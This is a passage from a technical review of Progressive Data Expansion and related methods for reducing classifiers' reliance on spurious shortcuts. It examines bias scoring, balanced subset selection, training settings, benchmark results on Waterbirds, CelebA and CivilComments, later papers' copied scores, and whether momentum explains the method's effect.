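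Such a network eventually memorizes the exceptions too. Once it assigns the same waterbird a probability of 0.99, the score falls to 0.01, and the image looks like an ordinary shortcut-consistent example. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, try to prevent this by training two biased networks side by side:

1. Give the networks the same architecture but different initial weights.
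2. For each example in a batch, check whether each network's probability for the correct label exceeds a threshold, which is 0.9 in the two-class tasks.
3. If both networks exceed it, the example probably follows the shortcut, so train both on it as usual. If neither does, skip the example.
4. If only one network exceeds it, that network may have memorized an exception. Change its weights in the direction that raises its loss on the example.
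5. After each epoch, subtract the average of the two probabilities from 1. The final score is the mean over all epochs.

Zhao and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by average precision, which is 100% if every shortcut-contradicting example scores higher than every consistent one:

| Scoring method | Colored MNIST, share 0.98 | CelebA variant, share 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 27.0% | 13.3% |
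| Averaging over epochs | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Also training only on confident examples | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Also using a second network | 98.8% | 67.6% |

One could build a starting subset from the scores by flagging every example above a cutoff and adding an equal number of unflagged examples from the same class. Zhao and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.8 to keep false alarms rare. Their method needs no shortcut labels for training, nor a labelled validation set for early stopping, because its accuracy hardly drops between the best epoch and the last. But the confidence threshold in the second step ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across their datasets, and it is hard to tell whether a chosen value is good without shortcut labels.

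They built the scores for a different purpose. Their main model trains on all the data from the start, and they rescale the loss on unflagged examples in every batch so that flagged and unflagged examples contribute about equally to the gradient. An expansion schedule would need only the scoring stage.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) deals with memorization more simply, by training an ordinary classifier on one part of the data and measuring its loss on a held-out part. From each class in the held-out part, it then takes the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest. A smaller $k$ gives a smaller subset, but a larger proportion of its high-loss examples are true exceptions.

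Clusters are another possible source of group labels. Fazla and Hashemi show that the Waterbirds images that a network represents as most similar often have the same background but different kinds of bird. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses such clusters to train a network to treat images of one class as similar if they come from different clusters, and images from the same cluster as different. To build a starting subset, one could instead take the same number of examples with each label from every cluster. The result depends on the quality of the clusters, and Zhao and colleagues found that clusters from ordinary biased networks were neither robust nor accurate.

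### How labelling errors unbalance the subset

On a version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of each kind of bird, 77.7% of the images flagged using Zhao and colleagues' scores contradicted the shortcut (precision), and the method found 65.2% of all such images (recall). Suppose the same rates held for the original training set, where 240 of the 4,795 images contradict the shortcut.

The method would find $0.652 \times 240 \approx 156$ of the exceptions. Since these are 77.7% of the flagged images, it would flag about 201 images, including 45 that are consistent with the shortcut. The other 4,594 images would still contain 84 undetected exceptions, or 1.8%.

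Pairing the 201 flagged images with 201 random unflagged ones gives this subset:

| | Consistent | Contradicting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 45 | 156 |
| Unflagged | 197 | 4 |
| Total | 242 | 160 |

The shortcut share is $242/402 \approx 0.60$, which is much better than 0.95 but still well above 0.504. In the model of Deng and colleagues, a share of 0.504 is already enough for a shortcut five times as strong as the core feature to dominate learning.

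If the precision is known, a different mixture can correct the error. With 201 flagged and only 116 unflagged images, about half of the subset contradicts the shortcut. But estimating the precision requires shortcut labels for a sample of the flagged images, and it may be easier to inspect all 201. Removing the 45 false alarms and pairing the remaining 156 images with 156 unflagged ones gives a share of about 0.49. Inspecting 201 images is far less work than labelling 4,795 backgrounds, but someone has to know what the shortcut is.

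The share may also overstate the problem. A biased network is most likely to misclassify contradicting images with very distinct backgrounds, while the consistent images it misclassifies may have ambiguous backgrounds. The contradicting images in the subset would then carry a stronger shortcut signal, which would partly make up for their smaller number. The share can also understate the problem, for instance if most of the flagged images are landbirds, so the selection should at least balance the two classes.

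Precision tends to fall as exceptions become rarer. On one version of Corrupted CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in which each class usually has its own kind of image distortion, precision was 96.3% when 95% of examples followed the shortcut and 76.0% when 99.5% did, although recall stayed above 92%. The method has nothing to find if there are no exceptions, and if the data have no shortcut, it picks out examples that are difficult for other reasons.

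### Ranking, selecting and pruning

A single cutoff treats all flagged examples alike. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) instead rank the examples in each class from most to least dependent on shortcuts. They assume that, at any point in training, the examples with the most shortcut features are the easiest to learn. In each epoch, their algorithm moves examples from the training set to the ranking if the network predicts their correct label with a probability above a fixed threshold. It orders the examples removed in the same epoch by that probability. The network continues training on the rest, with each example weighted by $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct label and $\beta$ is a constant. The weights favour the examples that are currently easiest, so that the network finishes learning one feature before it starts on the next.

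Kappiyath and colleagues compared *Sebra*'s ranking with the correct order on two datasets that have labels for two shortcuts. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. *Sebra* reached 0.85 on UrbanCars, a set of composite car images, and 0.69 on a CelebA task about smiling. Ranking examples by when an ordinary network learns them gave only 0.12 and 0.14. Removing examples after the network had learned them accounted for most of the improvement on UrbanCars, raising tau to 0.79 by itself.

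The ranking needs no shortcut labels, but Kappiyath and colleagues assume a small labelled validation set for tuning. They use the ranks for contrastive learning, which pulls the network's representations of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. An expansion schedule could start with equal numbers of examples from the two ends of each class's ranking. It would still need a rule for how many to take from each end, because a ranking does not show where the exceptions begin.

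In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi proposed a method that selects a subset directly. It separates difficulty caused by an image's background from difficulty caused by the bird. A first network learns the shortcut, with extra weight after each epoch on the examples with the lowest loss. A second network then trains with the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities added to its own output, so relearning the shortcut lowers its loss little on examples where the shortcut already gives the right answer. Each example gets two scores, which are its average losses over the training of the first and second networks.

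The method first clusters the examples by their loss in the first network. It then takes examples at random from the high-loss cluster, which should contain the exceptions, until it has used the whole cluster or filled the quota. It fills any remaining places from the other cluster. For large subsets, it chooses the examples with the easiest core features, but for small ones it draws from the whole range of difficulty to keep the subset diverse.

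An ordinary network trained on the 10% of the Waterbirds training set selected by the method reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group. A random 10% gave 62.2%, and a random group-balanced 10%, which requires group labels, gave 92.7%. On UrbanCars-B, the method reached 84.3%, compared with 84.0% for the group-balanced selection. The method used no group labels for training or validation.

A 10% subset suits Waterbirds particularly well because perfect clustering would select all 240 exceptions and fill the other half with consistent images, for a share of 0.5. At 20%, the share would be 0.75, and at 5% the subset would contain only exceptions, so a user has to match the size to the number of exceptions. On a Colored MNIST dataset with a share of 0.995, a 10% subset cannot have a share below 0.95, yet the method still achieved 83.4% on the worst group, compared with 1.8% for a random subset.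 This success must come partly from which consistent examples the method keeps. Fazla and Hashemi intended the subset as a complete training set but suggest it could also be part of a larger pipeline. The subset would need a share closer to 0.5 to serve as the start of an expansion schedule.

Their preference for easy core features builds on Mulchandani and Kim (2025), *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. As Fazla and Hashemi describe that work, even a few examples with a simple shortcut and a complex core feature can make a model rely mainly on the shortcut. Pruning such examples removes a cause of the problem but hardly changes the share of consistent images. Removing 500 consistent images from Waterbirds, for example, would lower the share only from 0.950 to 0.944. Pruning could therefore help choose the consistent half of a starting subset, but it would not balance the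 subset.

General-purpose methods for selecting a small training set don't reliably produce a balanced one. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested five ways of scoring examples and five rules for selecting from those scores, using ten datasets. The subset's bias depended on the score, the selection rule and the subset's size. Fazla and Hashemi found that choosing the hardest 10% of examples by EL2N, a common measure of difficulty, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds but 35.2% on the image dataset MetaShift, where random selection gave 66.0%.

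Only the selection by Deng and colleagues was designed for an expansion schedule:

| Method | Shortcut labels for training | Labelled validation data | Original use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Start of gradual expansion |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | Balancing gradients on all data |
| Kappiyath and colleagues | No | Yes, for tuning | Contrastive learning |
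| Fazla and Hashemi | No | No | One fixed training set |

### Several shortcuts, and shortcuts nobody has named

Balancing one shortcut leaves the others unchanged, so data with several shortcuts need more careful selection. UrbanCars has 4,000 images of urban cars and 4,000 of country cars, with two shortcuts, the background and an additional object such as a fire hydrant or an animal. Suppose each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the images, independently of the other.

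With labels for both shortcuts, there are eight groups. Only 0.25% of the images, or 10 per class, contradict both shortcuts, so strict balance leaves 80 images. The looser rule requires only equal numbers of urban and country cars within each combination of background and object, which leaves 800 images. In this subset, neither shortcut predicts the label, alone or together with the other.

Without labels, selecting from the two ends of a ranking can make the weaker shortcut more predictive of the label. Suppose the ranking is perfect and the background is the stronger shortcut. The last 200 images of each class then include the 10 that contradict both shortcuts and 190 that contradict only the background. The first 200 are consistent with both. These 400 images balance the background, but the object agrees with the label in 390 of them, or 97.5%. Balancing both shortcuts also requires images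 from the middle of the ranking, where the background agrees with the label and the object does not.

Bias scores have a similar limitation, because they reflect whichever shortcut the biased network learns. Zhao and colleagues tested their full method on digits with two coloured halves, where one colour agreed with the label in 99% of the training images and the other in 95%. Average accuracy over the four combinations of agreeing and disagreeing colours was 77.5%, higher than for the four methods they compared it with, but accuracy on the worst combination was only 24.3%.

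*Sebra* can find a sequence of shortcuts without anyone naming them. Kappiyath and colleagues illustrate this with cows that usually stand on grass in daylight and camels that usually stand in the desert at night. A network first learns the background. Once the algorithm removes the images that the background explains, the network learns the lighting, and once the images that the lighting explains are gone too, it learns the animals. The algorithm does not indicate which of these features is the animal, so someone still has to look at the images to decide where the shortcuts end. A shortcut that is harder to learn than the core feature would come after it in the sequence, and this cutoff would miss it.

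## Running Progressive Data Expansion, and what it achieved

Progressive Data Expansion is an ordinary training loop on a training set that grows. The pseudocode by Deng and colleagues comes down to six steps:

1. Split the training set by label and shortcut value, and draw equally many examples from every group. Call this subset $S^0$ and its size $n_0$.
2. Warm up by training on $S^0$ alone for $T_0$ passes.
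3. Draw $m$ examples that are not yet in use and add them to the training set.
4. Train on the enlarged set for $J$ passes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been $K$ additions.
6. Return the checkpoint, from any point in the run, that had the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

After $k$ additions, the training set has $n_0 + km$ examples, including all the warm-up examples. The loss is the unweighted average over this set, as in ordinary training. Each update uses momentum.

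The text accompanying the pseudocode explains how to draw the new examples, which the pseudocode itself omits. Each addition takes about the same number from every group that still has examples left, and only the final additions come entirely from the largest groups. This makes a large difference on Waterbirds. The warm-up set already contains all 56 waterbirds on land, so an addition of 10 images takes three or four from each of the other three groups. About a third of the new images therefore contradict the shortcut, until the 128 remaining landbirds on water run out after about 38 additions. By then the training set has about 600 images and a shortcut share of 0.6. If the draws ignored the groups, 97% of the new images would be shortcut-consistent from the first addition.

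The last step can return a network from the middle of the expansion, or even from the warm-up.

### Settings for the three datasets

Deng and colleagues used these settings for their main results:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 16 |
| Warm-up passes ($T_0$) | 140 | 16 | 15 |
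| Examples per addition ($m$) | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| Passes after each addition ($J$) | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, which discourages the network from fitting the training data with very large weights.

Each pass covers only the current training set, so the 140 warm-up passes on Waterbirds process 31,360 images, fewer than seven passes over the full dataset would. With four batches per pass, the warm-up takes 560 updates and uses each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land 140 times.

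The pseudocode has a single learning rate, but the command that Deng and colleagues released for Waterbirds cuts the rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 when the warm-up ends. The commands for CelebA and CivilComments do not include this cut. Deng and colleagues describe a lower rate after the warm-up as essential, although the exact size of the cut matters less.

The schedule has several settings that ordinary training doesn't: the length of the warm-up, the number and size of the additions, and the number of passes between them. Deng and colleagues list this extra tuning as a limitation. The values they used differ a lot between datasets, and they give no rule for choosing values for a new one.

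### Scores in the 2023 comparison

Deng and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and a transformer, the usual type of network for language, for CivilComments. They ran ordinary training, the balanced subset, GroupDRO and the schedule themselves, and took the other scores from earlier papers. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent:

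| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 70.0 / 97.1 | 45.0 / 94.8 | 58.2 / 92.2 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
| Balanced subset alone | 86.9 / 89.2 | 86.1 / 91.3 | 64.7 / 83.7 |
| GroupDRO | 86.7 / 93.2 | 86.3 / 92.9 | 69.4 / 89.6 |
| Last-layer retraining on training data | 90.2 / 97.0 | 80.7 / 90.6 | 58.0 / 92.0 |
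| Last-layer retraining on validation data | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| Progressive Data Expansion | 90.3 / 92.4 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 71.5 / 86.3 |

Progressive Data Expansion had the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments and the second best on Waterbirds. It beat GroupDRO by 3.6 points on Waterbirds, 4.7 on CelebA and 2.1 on CivilComments. It beat training on the balanced subset alone by 3.4, 4.9 and 6.8 points, respectively. The 6.8-point margin is the least certain, because the subset-only scores on CivilComments had a spread of ±7.8 points.

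Retraining the last layer on validation data scored 2.6 points higher than the schedule on Waterbirds, but 2.7 and 1.4 points lower on the other two datasets. It had the advantage of learning from the labelled validation data, which the schedule uses only to choose a checkpoint. When last-layer retraining used only training data, it tied with the schedule on the worst group of Waterbirds and had a much higher average accuracy, but it was 10 points behind on CelebA and 13 points behind on CivilComments.

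The schedule improved worst-group accuracy but somewhat lowered average accuracy. The drop was largest on CivilComments, where the schedule's average accuracy was 5.9 points below that of ordinary training and 3.3 points below that of GroupDRO. On CelebA, the schedule lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points compared with ordinary training and raised worst-group accuracy by 46 points.

One difference in the setup favoured the schedule on Waterbirds. Its score of 90.3% includes data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, while the 86.7% for GroupDRO does not. Deng and colleagues also ran the other two combinations:

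| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | GroupDRO | Schedule | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without augmentation | 86.7% | 88.9% | 2.2 |
| With augmentation | 85.7% | 90.3% | 4.6 |

Progressive Data Expansion still outperforms GroupDRO when neither method uses augmentation, but by a smaller margin. Deng and colleagues suggest that augmentation doesn't help GroupDRO because the random changes slow convergence, and GroupDRO already trains slowly.

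### Training time

Deng and colleagues measured speed by how much data a network had processed when it reached its best validation score. They counted the data in epochs of the full training set, so a pass over a small subset counted as a fraction of an epoch.

| | GroupDRO | Schedule | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 92 | 8.9 | 10 |
| CelebA | 23.7 | 0.7 | 34 |
| CivilComments | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

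Most of the difference on the image datasets comes from the learning rate, which was 0.01 for the schedule and 0.00001 for GroupDRO. On CivilComments both methods used 0.00001, and the advantage nearly disappeared.

GroupDRO is less accurate at the higher learning rate. With the schedule's learning rate and weight decay, it reached its best checkpoint on Waterbirds after about 15 epochs, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 77.3%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to GroupDRO's batches, which contain equal numbers of examples from every group. The largest group in Waterbirds is about 62 times the size of the smallest, so the network trains on each waterbird on land about 62 times before it has trained on every landbird on land once. If training is fast, the network fits the small groups completely before it has trained on most of the examples in the large ones. The later gradients then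 come mainly from the large groups, as in ordinary training. The schedule avoids this during the warm-up because every group is equally small.

The measure leaves out some of the computation. A run has to continue past its best checkpoint before anyone can tell that it was the best. The released command for CivilComments trains for 108 passes, or about eight full epochs by the settings above, although the best checkpoint came after 2.1 epochs on average. The measure also omits validation. A warm-up pass on Waterbirds trains on 224 images, while each validation check processes 1,199. A check is faster per image because it computes no gradients, but checking after every pass would still add considerably to the total.

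### How much data the selected networks had seen

The expansion is meant to let the network use all the data. Deng and colleagues describe the schedule as adding examples until the training set is complete. For Waterbirds, they plot the additions and mark the point of early stopping, but they do not state how many examples the selected networks had trained on. That number can be calculated from their settings for all three datasets.

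If $N$ is the size of the full training set, the number of full epochs by the end of the $k$-th addition is

$$E(k) = \frac{1}{N}\left(T_0\, n_0 + J\sum_{i=1}^{k}(n_0 + i\,m)\right).$$

The first term is the warm-up. Each term of the sum is one pass over the enlarged training set, and $J$ is the number of such passes after each addition. For Waterbirds, this gives:

| End of | Training set | Images processed so far | Full epochs |
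| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 224 | 31,360 | 6.5 |
| Addition 1 | 234 | 33,700 | 7.0 |
| Addition 2 | 244 | 36,140 | 7.5 |
| Addition 3 | 254 | 38,680 | 8.1 |
| Addition 4 | 264 | 41,320 | 8.6 |
| Addition 5 | 274 | 44,060 | 9.2 |

The best checkpoint came after 8.9 epochs on average, which falls between the last two rows. By then the network had trained on 274 different images out of 4,795. The spread of ±1.8 epochs between runs corresponds to training sets of 244 to 304 images, still a small fraction of the total.

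The same calculation for all three datasets gives:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up, in full epochs | 6.5 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Best checkpoint, in full epochs | 8.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Additions made by then | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Training set at that point | 274 | 5,598 | 17,305 |
| Full training set | 4,795 | 162,770 | 269,038 |
| Fraction seen | 5.7% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

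On CelebA, the average run reached its best checkpoint during the first expansion, which added 50 images to the original 5,548. The timing varied by ±0.3 epochs, and a run that reached its best checkpoint 0.3 epochs earlier than average would have done so before the warm-up ended.

The released commands support these figures, since they use the same warm-up lengths, intervals and addition sizes as the paper. The CivilComments command also sets the run to 108 passes, which leaves room for 47 additions. The training set therefore reaches about 27,800 comments by the end, or 10% of the total, and no checkpoint from that run could have been trained on the other 90%. The commands for Waterbirds and CelebA do not set a run length.

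Completing the expansion with these settings would take far longer than any of the reported training times. Waterbirds needs 458 additions to include every image, and the ten passes after each addition total about 2,400 full epochs. GroupDRO reached its best checkpoint after 92 epochs. The totals are about 16,000 epochs for CelebA and 900 for CivilComments. The schedule is fast because the selected checkpoint comes early. A version that used all the data would need larger additions or fewer passes between them to stay fast.

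The selected networks had also been trained on data with little imbalance. If each addition to the Waterbirds set draws equally from the available groups, the shortcut share is 0.53 after five additions. If the images were drawn without regard to group, it would be 0.59, compared with 0.95 in the full dataset. On CelebA, an even draw of 50 images adds about 17 blond women to the existing 1,387, so blond men still make up almost half of the blond class. The share on CivilComments is harder to estimate because it depends on which of the 512 groups still had comments.

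These scores therefore show that a network trained on a small, nearly balanced part of the data can have high worst-group accuracy, which the balanced subset alone had already shown to a lesser degree. They do not show that a network stays free of the shortcut after training on all the data. Testing that would require measuring worst-group accuracy after a complete expansion.

Deng and colleagues also ran the schedule on the simulated data, where it scored 93.0% on the worst group, compared with 0% for ordinary training. They trained all these models to convergence, so this experiment is a better test of later training than the benchmarks. However, they do not report the size or number of the additions, so the amount of data seen is again unclear.

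### What the expansion added

Deng and colleagues also reported scores for the end of the warm-up and for the final network:

| | Worst group, after warm-up | Worst group, final | Average, after warm-up | Average, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 87.8% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.7% | 71.5% | 78.8% | 86.3% |

They conclude that most of the learning happens during the warm-up and that the expansion continues along the same path. The warm-up accounts for 16.0 of the 20.3 points by which the schedule beats ordinary training on Waterbirds, and for 42.8 of the 46.0 points on CelebA.

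It is less clear that the added data caused the remaining gain of three to four points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 3.2 points, although the selected networks had trained on an average of only 50 new images, 0.9% of their training set. None of these images showed a blond man, because the warm-up set already included every image of a blond man in the training data.

Other parts of the procedure could explain such a rise. The network trains for several more passes on the images it has already seen. The comparison is also between a checkpoint taken at a fixed time, the end of the warm-up, and one chosen for its validation score. If worst-group accuracy fluctuates from pass to pass, the chosen checkpoint will usually be better even when the network has learned nothing new. On Waterbirds, the learning rate also falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. When Deng and colleagues left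 the rate unchanged, the final worst-group accuracy was 85.4%, slightly below the 86.0% at the end of the warm-up.

A suitable control would continue training on the balanced subset alone, with the same number of updates, learning-rate cut and rule for choosing a checkpoint. The subset-only baseline is similar, but Deng and colleagues do not list its settings. It reached 86.1% on CelebA and 64.7% on CivilComments, while the network at the end of the warm-up, trained on the same kind of subset, reached 87.8% and 67.7%. When similar runs differ this much, a gain of three or four points is hard to attribute to the expansion.

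The evidence that adding data helps is strongest on CivilComments. By the average stopping point, the training set had grown by 3,600 comments, or 26%, and average accuracy had risen by 7.5 points. A warm-up set with at most 150 comments from each group contains few of the common kinds, such as comments that mention no identity. Adding a few thousand comments could plausibly improve average accuracy for that reason.

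### Scores that later papers copied

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 include the schedule in their comparisons, but many of the scores they list come from the original 2023 paper. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes its results for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments from that paper. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) does the same for the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. The 90.3% on Waterbirds in all three papers therefore comes from a single set of runs.

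*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses the schedule as a baseline, both alone and combined with a penalty proposed in *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The penalty limits the size and complexity of the features in the network's last layer, and it can be added to many training methods. The 2026 paper takes baseline scores from the original publications where it can. Its own method adapts a vision transformer, while a score for the schedule copied from the 2023 publication would come from a ResNet-50, so the two methods would be compared on different networks.

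Copying also makes the schedule's lead over GroupDRO depend on which GroupDRO score a paper uses:

| Source of the GroupDRO scores | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues' own runs | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Comparison by Park and colleagues | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Comparison by Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Schedule, 2023 score in all three | 90.3% | 91.0% |

On Waterbirds, Progressive Data Expansion scores between 11.7 points above GroupDRO and 0.3 points below it. On CelebA, it leads in every comparison, by 1.7 to 4.7 points. The original 3.6-point lead on Waterbirds is therefore smaller than the variation in GroupDRO's score between papers.

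### New runs on other datasets

Park and colleagues ran the schedule themselves on three datasets that the 2023 paper had not used. The first is a two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which the network distinguishes low digits from high ones and colour is the shortcut. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that recognizes every digit would still score only about 75%. In MetaShift, the network distinguishes cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the background is indoors or outdoors. In MultiNLI, the network classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words such as "not", which are common in contradictions.

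The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST, share 0.80 | 30.9% | 73.1% | 72.9% |
| Colored MNIST, share 0.90 | 7.8% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Colored MNIST, share 0.95 | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| Colored MNIST, share 0.99 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 47.5% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 78.1% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 65.8% |

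On Colored MNIST, the schedule works far better than ordinary training at every share and about as well as GroupDRO up to 0.95. Jo and colleagues also found the two methods close on the same kind of data with a share of 0.80, where the schedule reached 72.6% and GroupDRO 73.1%. At 0.99, the schedule leads GroupDRO by 8.8 points, but this lead is uncertain because the schedule's runs varied by ±8.9 points. Deng and colleagues designed the method for very strong shortcuts like this one. The smallest group has only 138 images at that share, so a strictly balanced subset contains just 552 of the 30,000 images.

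On MetaShift and MultiNLI, the schedule did worse than ordinary training. The scores for ordinary training show that the shortcut does less harm in these datasets, so starting from balanced data can help less and may hurt more by leaving out data. A strictly balanced subset would have 784 of the 2,276 training images in MetaShift and about 9,100 of the 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI. Average accuracy on MultiNLI was 69.1% with the schedule and 80.9% with ordinary training, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the network trained with the schedule had not learned the task itself as well.

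Poor tuning could produce the same pattern. Park and colleagues report a random search over every method's settings, but the settings they list do not include the schedule's warm-up length or addition size. They took the other two methods' MetaShift and MultiNLI scores from an earlier benchmark whose protocol they followed. Neither they nor Jo and colleagues report how much of the data the schedule had added when they selected a checkpoint, so their runs do not establish what happens after a complete expansion.

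### Missing and unrepresentative groups

In another test on Colored MNIST, Park and colleagues removed one of the four groups from the training data, so the low digits appeared in only one colour while the high digits appeared in both. Worst-group accuracy was 8.3% for the schedule, 9.7% for ordinary training and 44.1% for GroupDRO. Their own method, which penalizes a classifier for relying on differences between groups of the same class, reached 59.6%.

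A warm-up cannot work as intended on such data, because strict balance is impossible when a group is empty. If the subset instead has equal numbers of images from the other three groups, two thirds of them are consistent with the shortcut and one colour appears only on high digits, so the network can learn the shortcut before the expansion begins. The schedule still had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, 71.0%, so the average alone would not have revealed the failure.

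Jo and colleagues tested a less extreme problem, in which the smallest group is present in training but looks different at test time. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards and grebes in the training set and seabirds such as puffins and albatrosses in the test set. In their version of CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the test images of one small group by 90 degrees. The worst-group accuracies, with the spread over three runs, were:

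| Changed dataset | GroupDRO | Schedule | Jo and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 91.7 ± 0.3% | 84.4 ± 4.6% | 93.7 ± 0.2% |
| CelebA | 59.8 ± 3.2% | 56.3 ± 11.2% | 72.1 ± 2.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 65.9 ± 8.2% | 65.3 ± 11.1% | 71.8 ± 2.8% |

Their method extends GroupDRO. During training, it shifts the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that raises the loss. It allows larger shifts for smaller groups because their few examples are less likely to be representative.

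The schedule's clearest weakness is on Waterbirds, where it was 7.3 points behind GroupDRO. The warm-up might be the cause. A quarter of its images come from the smallest group, and the network sees each of those images many times, so it could learn what those particular birds look like instead of what waterbirds have in common. But GroupDRO also repeats images from the smallest group often, and Jo and colleagues did not test the cause.

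The drop on CelebA is larger, from 91.0% on the standard test to 56.3%. GroupDRO fell almost as far, from 89.3% to 59.8%, so most of this loss is not specific to the schedule. The schedule's results also varied by ±11.2 points between runs, much more than the difference between the two methods.

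## What preserves the early learning once unbalanced data arrive

Traces of the shortcut that remain after a balanced warm-up can grow once unbalanced data arrive. Four parts of Progressive Data Expansion could limit this growth: momentum, the small gradients from examples the network already classifies correctly, the low learning rate after the warm-up, and the balanced examples kept in the training set. Deng and colleagues attribute the effect to momentum.

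### The momentum explanation

Deng and colleagues build on a 2022 result by Jelassi and Li. Once gradient descent with momentum has begun to learn a feature, its running average of past gradients has a large component along that feature. After a balanced warm-up, that feature is the core one. Even if the new data contribute only a weak core gradient, the old gradients add to it. Deng and colleagues argue that this makes the core feature grow faster than the shortcut, as if it were the stronger of the two.

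Old gradients fade quickly from momentum. With a momentum coefficient of $\gamma$, a gradient from $h$ steps ago has $\gamma^h$ times the weight of the newest one. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) express this as a half-life of $\log 0.5/\log\gamma$ steps in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how training history affects a network. The half-life is 6.6 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$, 69 steps for 0.99 and 693 steps for 0.999. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gradient keeps less than 0.003% of its weight after 100 steps.

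On Waterbirds, the ten passes after the first addition take 40 updates. If the coefficient was 0.9, as in the simulations, the warm-up gradients make up 1.5% of the running average when the second addition arrives and 0.02% when the third does. The average run reached its best checkpoint roughly 200 updates after the warm-up, when the warm-up gradients' share would have been about a billionth.

If $g$ is the running average at the end of the warm-up, the total push from the leftover momentum is also small:

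$$\eta g(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\eta g = 9\,\eta g.$$

This equals nine more steps along the average gradient from the end of the warm-up. The warm-up itself took 800 steps in the simulations and 560 on Waterbirds. Cutting the learning rate on Waterbirds reduces this amount further, to less than a tenth of one step at the original rate.

Momentum also does not favour the core feature. It averages whatever gradients the data produce, and after a few dozen updates these come from the unbalanced data. In the simulations, ordinary training learned the shortcut faster with momentum than without it, and scored 0% on the worst group in both cases.

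Even so, a short push could have a lasting effect if the first updates after new data are added determine which feature becomes dominant. Only experiments can show whether they do.

### What the resets changed

In the simulations, Deng and colleagues set the momentum to zero after the warm-up and changed nothing else. They did this both for gradual expansion and for a version that adds all the remaining data at once. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

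| | Momentum kept | Momentum reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual expansion | 93.01% | 92.51% |
| All remaining data at once | 74.24% | 67.69% |

With gradual expansion, resetting the momentum lowered the score by half a point. That is less than the gap between the two scores reported for the version without a reset, 93.01% in the main text and 94.32% in an appendix. When all the data arrived at once, the reset lowered the score by 6.6 points. Momentum may matter more there because the shortcut gradient jumps, but without a reported spread between runs, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance. Adding the data gradually had a much larger effect than keeping the momentum, raising the score by 19 points with the momentum kept and 25 points with the reset.

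On Waterbirds, by contrast, accuracy fell quickly after a reset at the end of the warm-up, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the network had begun to learn the shortcut. But in this experiment they reinitialized the optimizer, the component that computes the updates, which holds the learning rate as well as the momentum. They do not say what learning rate the new optimizer used. If it rose from 0.0001 back to 0.01, each update became a hundred times larger for the same gradient, which could explain the fall without any role for momentum. They show the fall as a single curve and give no figures for repeated runs.

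Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe a test that would separate these causes. Applied to this schedule, it would work as follows:

1. Save the complete state of training at the end of the warm-up, including the weights, the momentum and the learning rate.
2. Make two copies and set the momentum to zero in one of them.
3. Train both copies on identical batches, with identical random changes to the images, for one or two half-lives, or about 7 to 13 steps.
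4. Continue normal training and compare the copies at the end of this window and at the end of the run.
5. Repeat with at least five random seeds and report the average difference with a confidence interval.

They propose the test as a general protocol and have not applied it to shortcuts.

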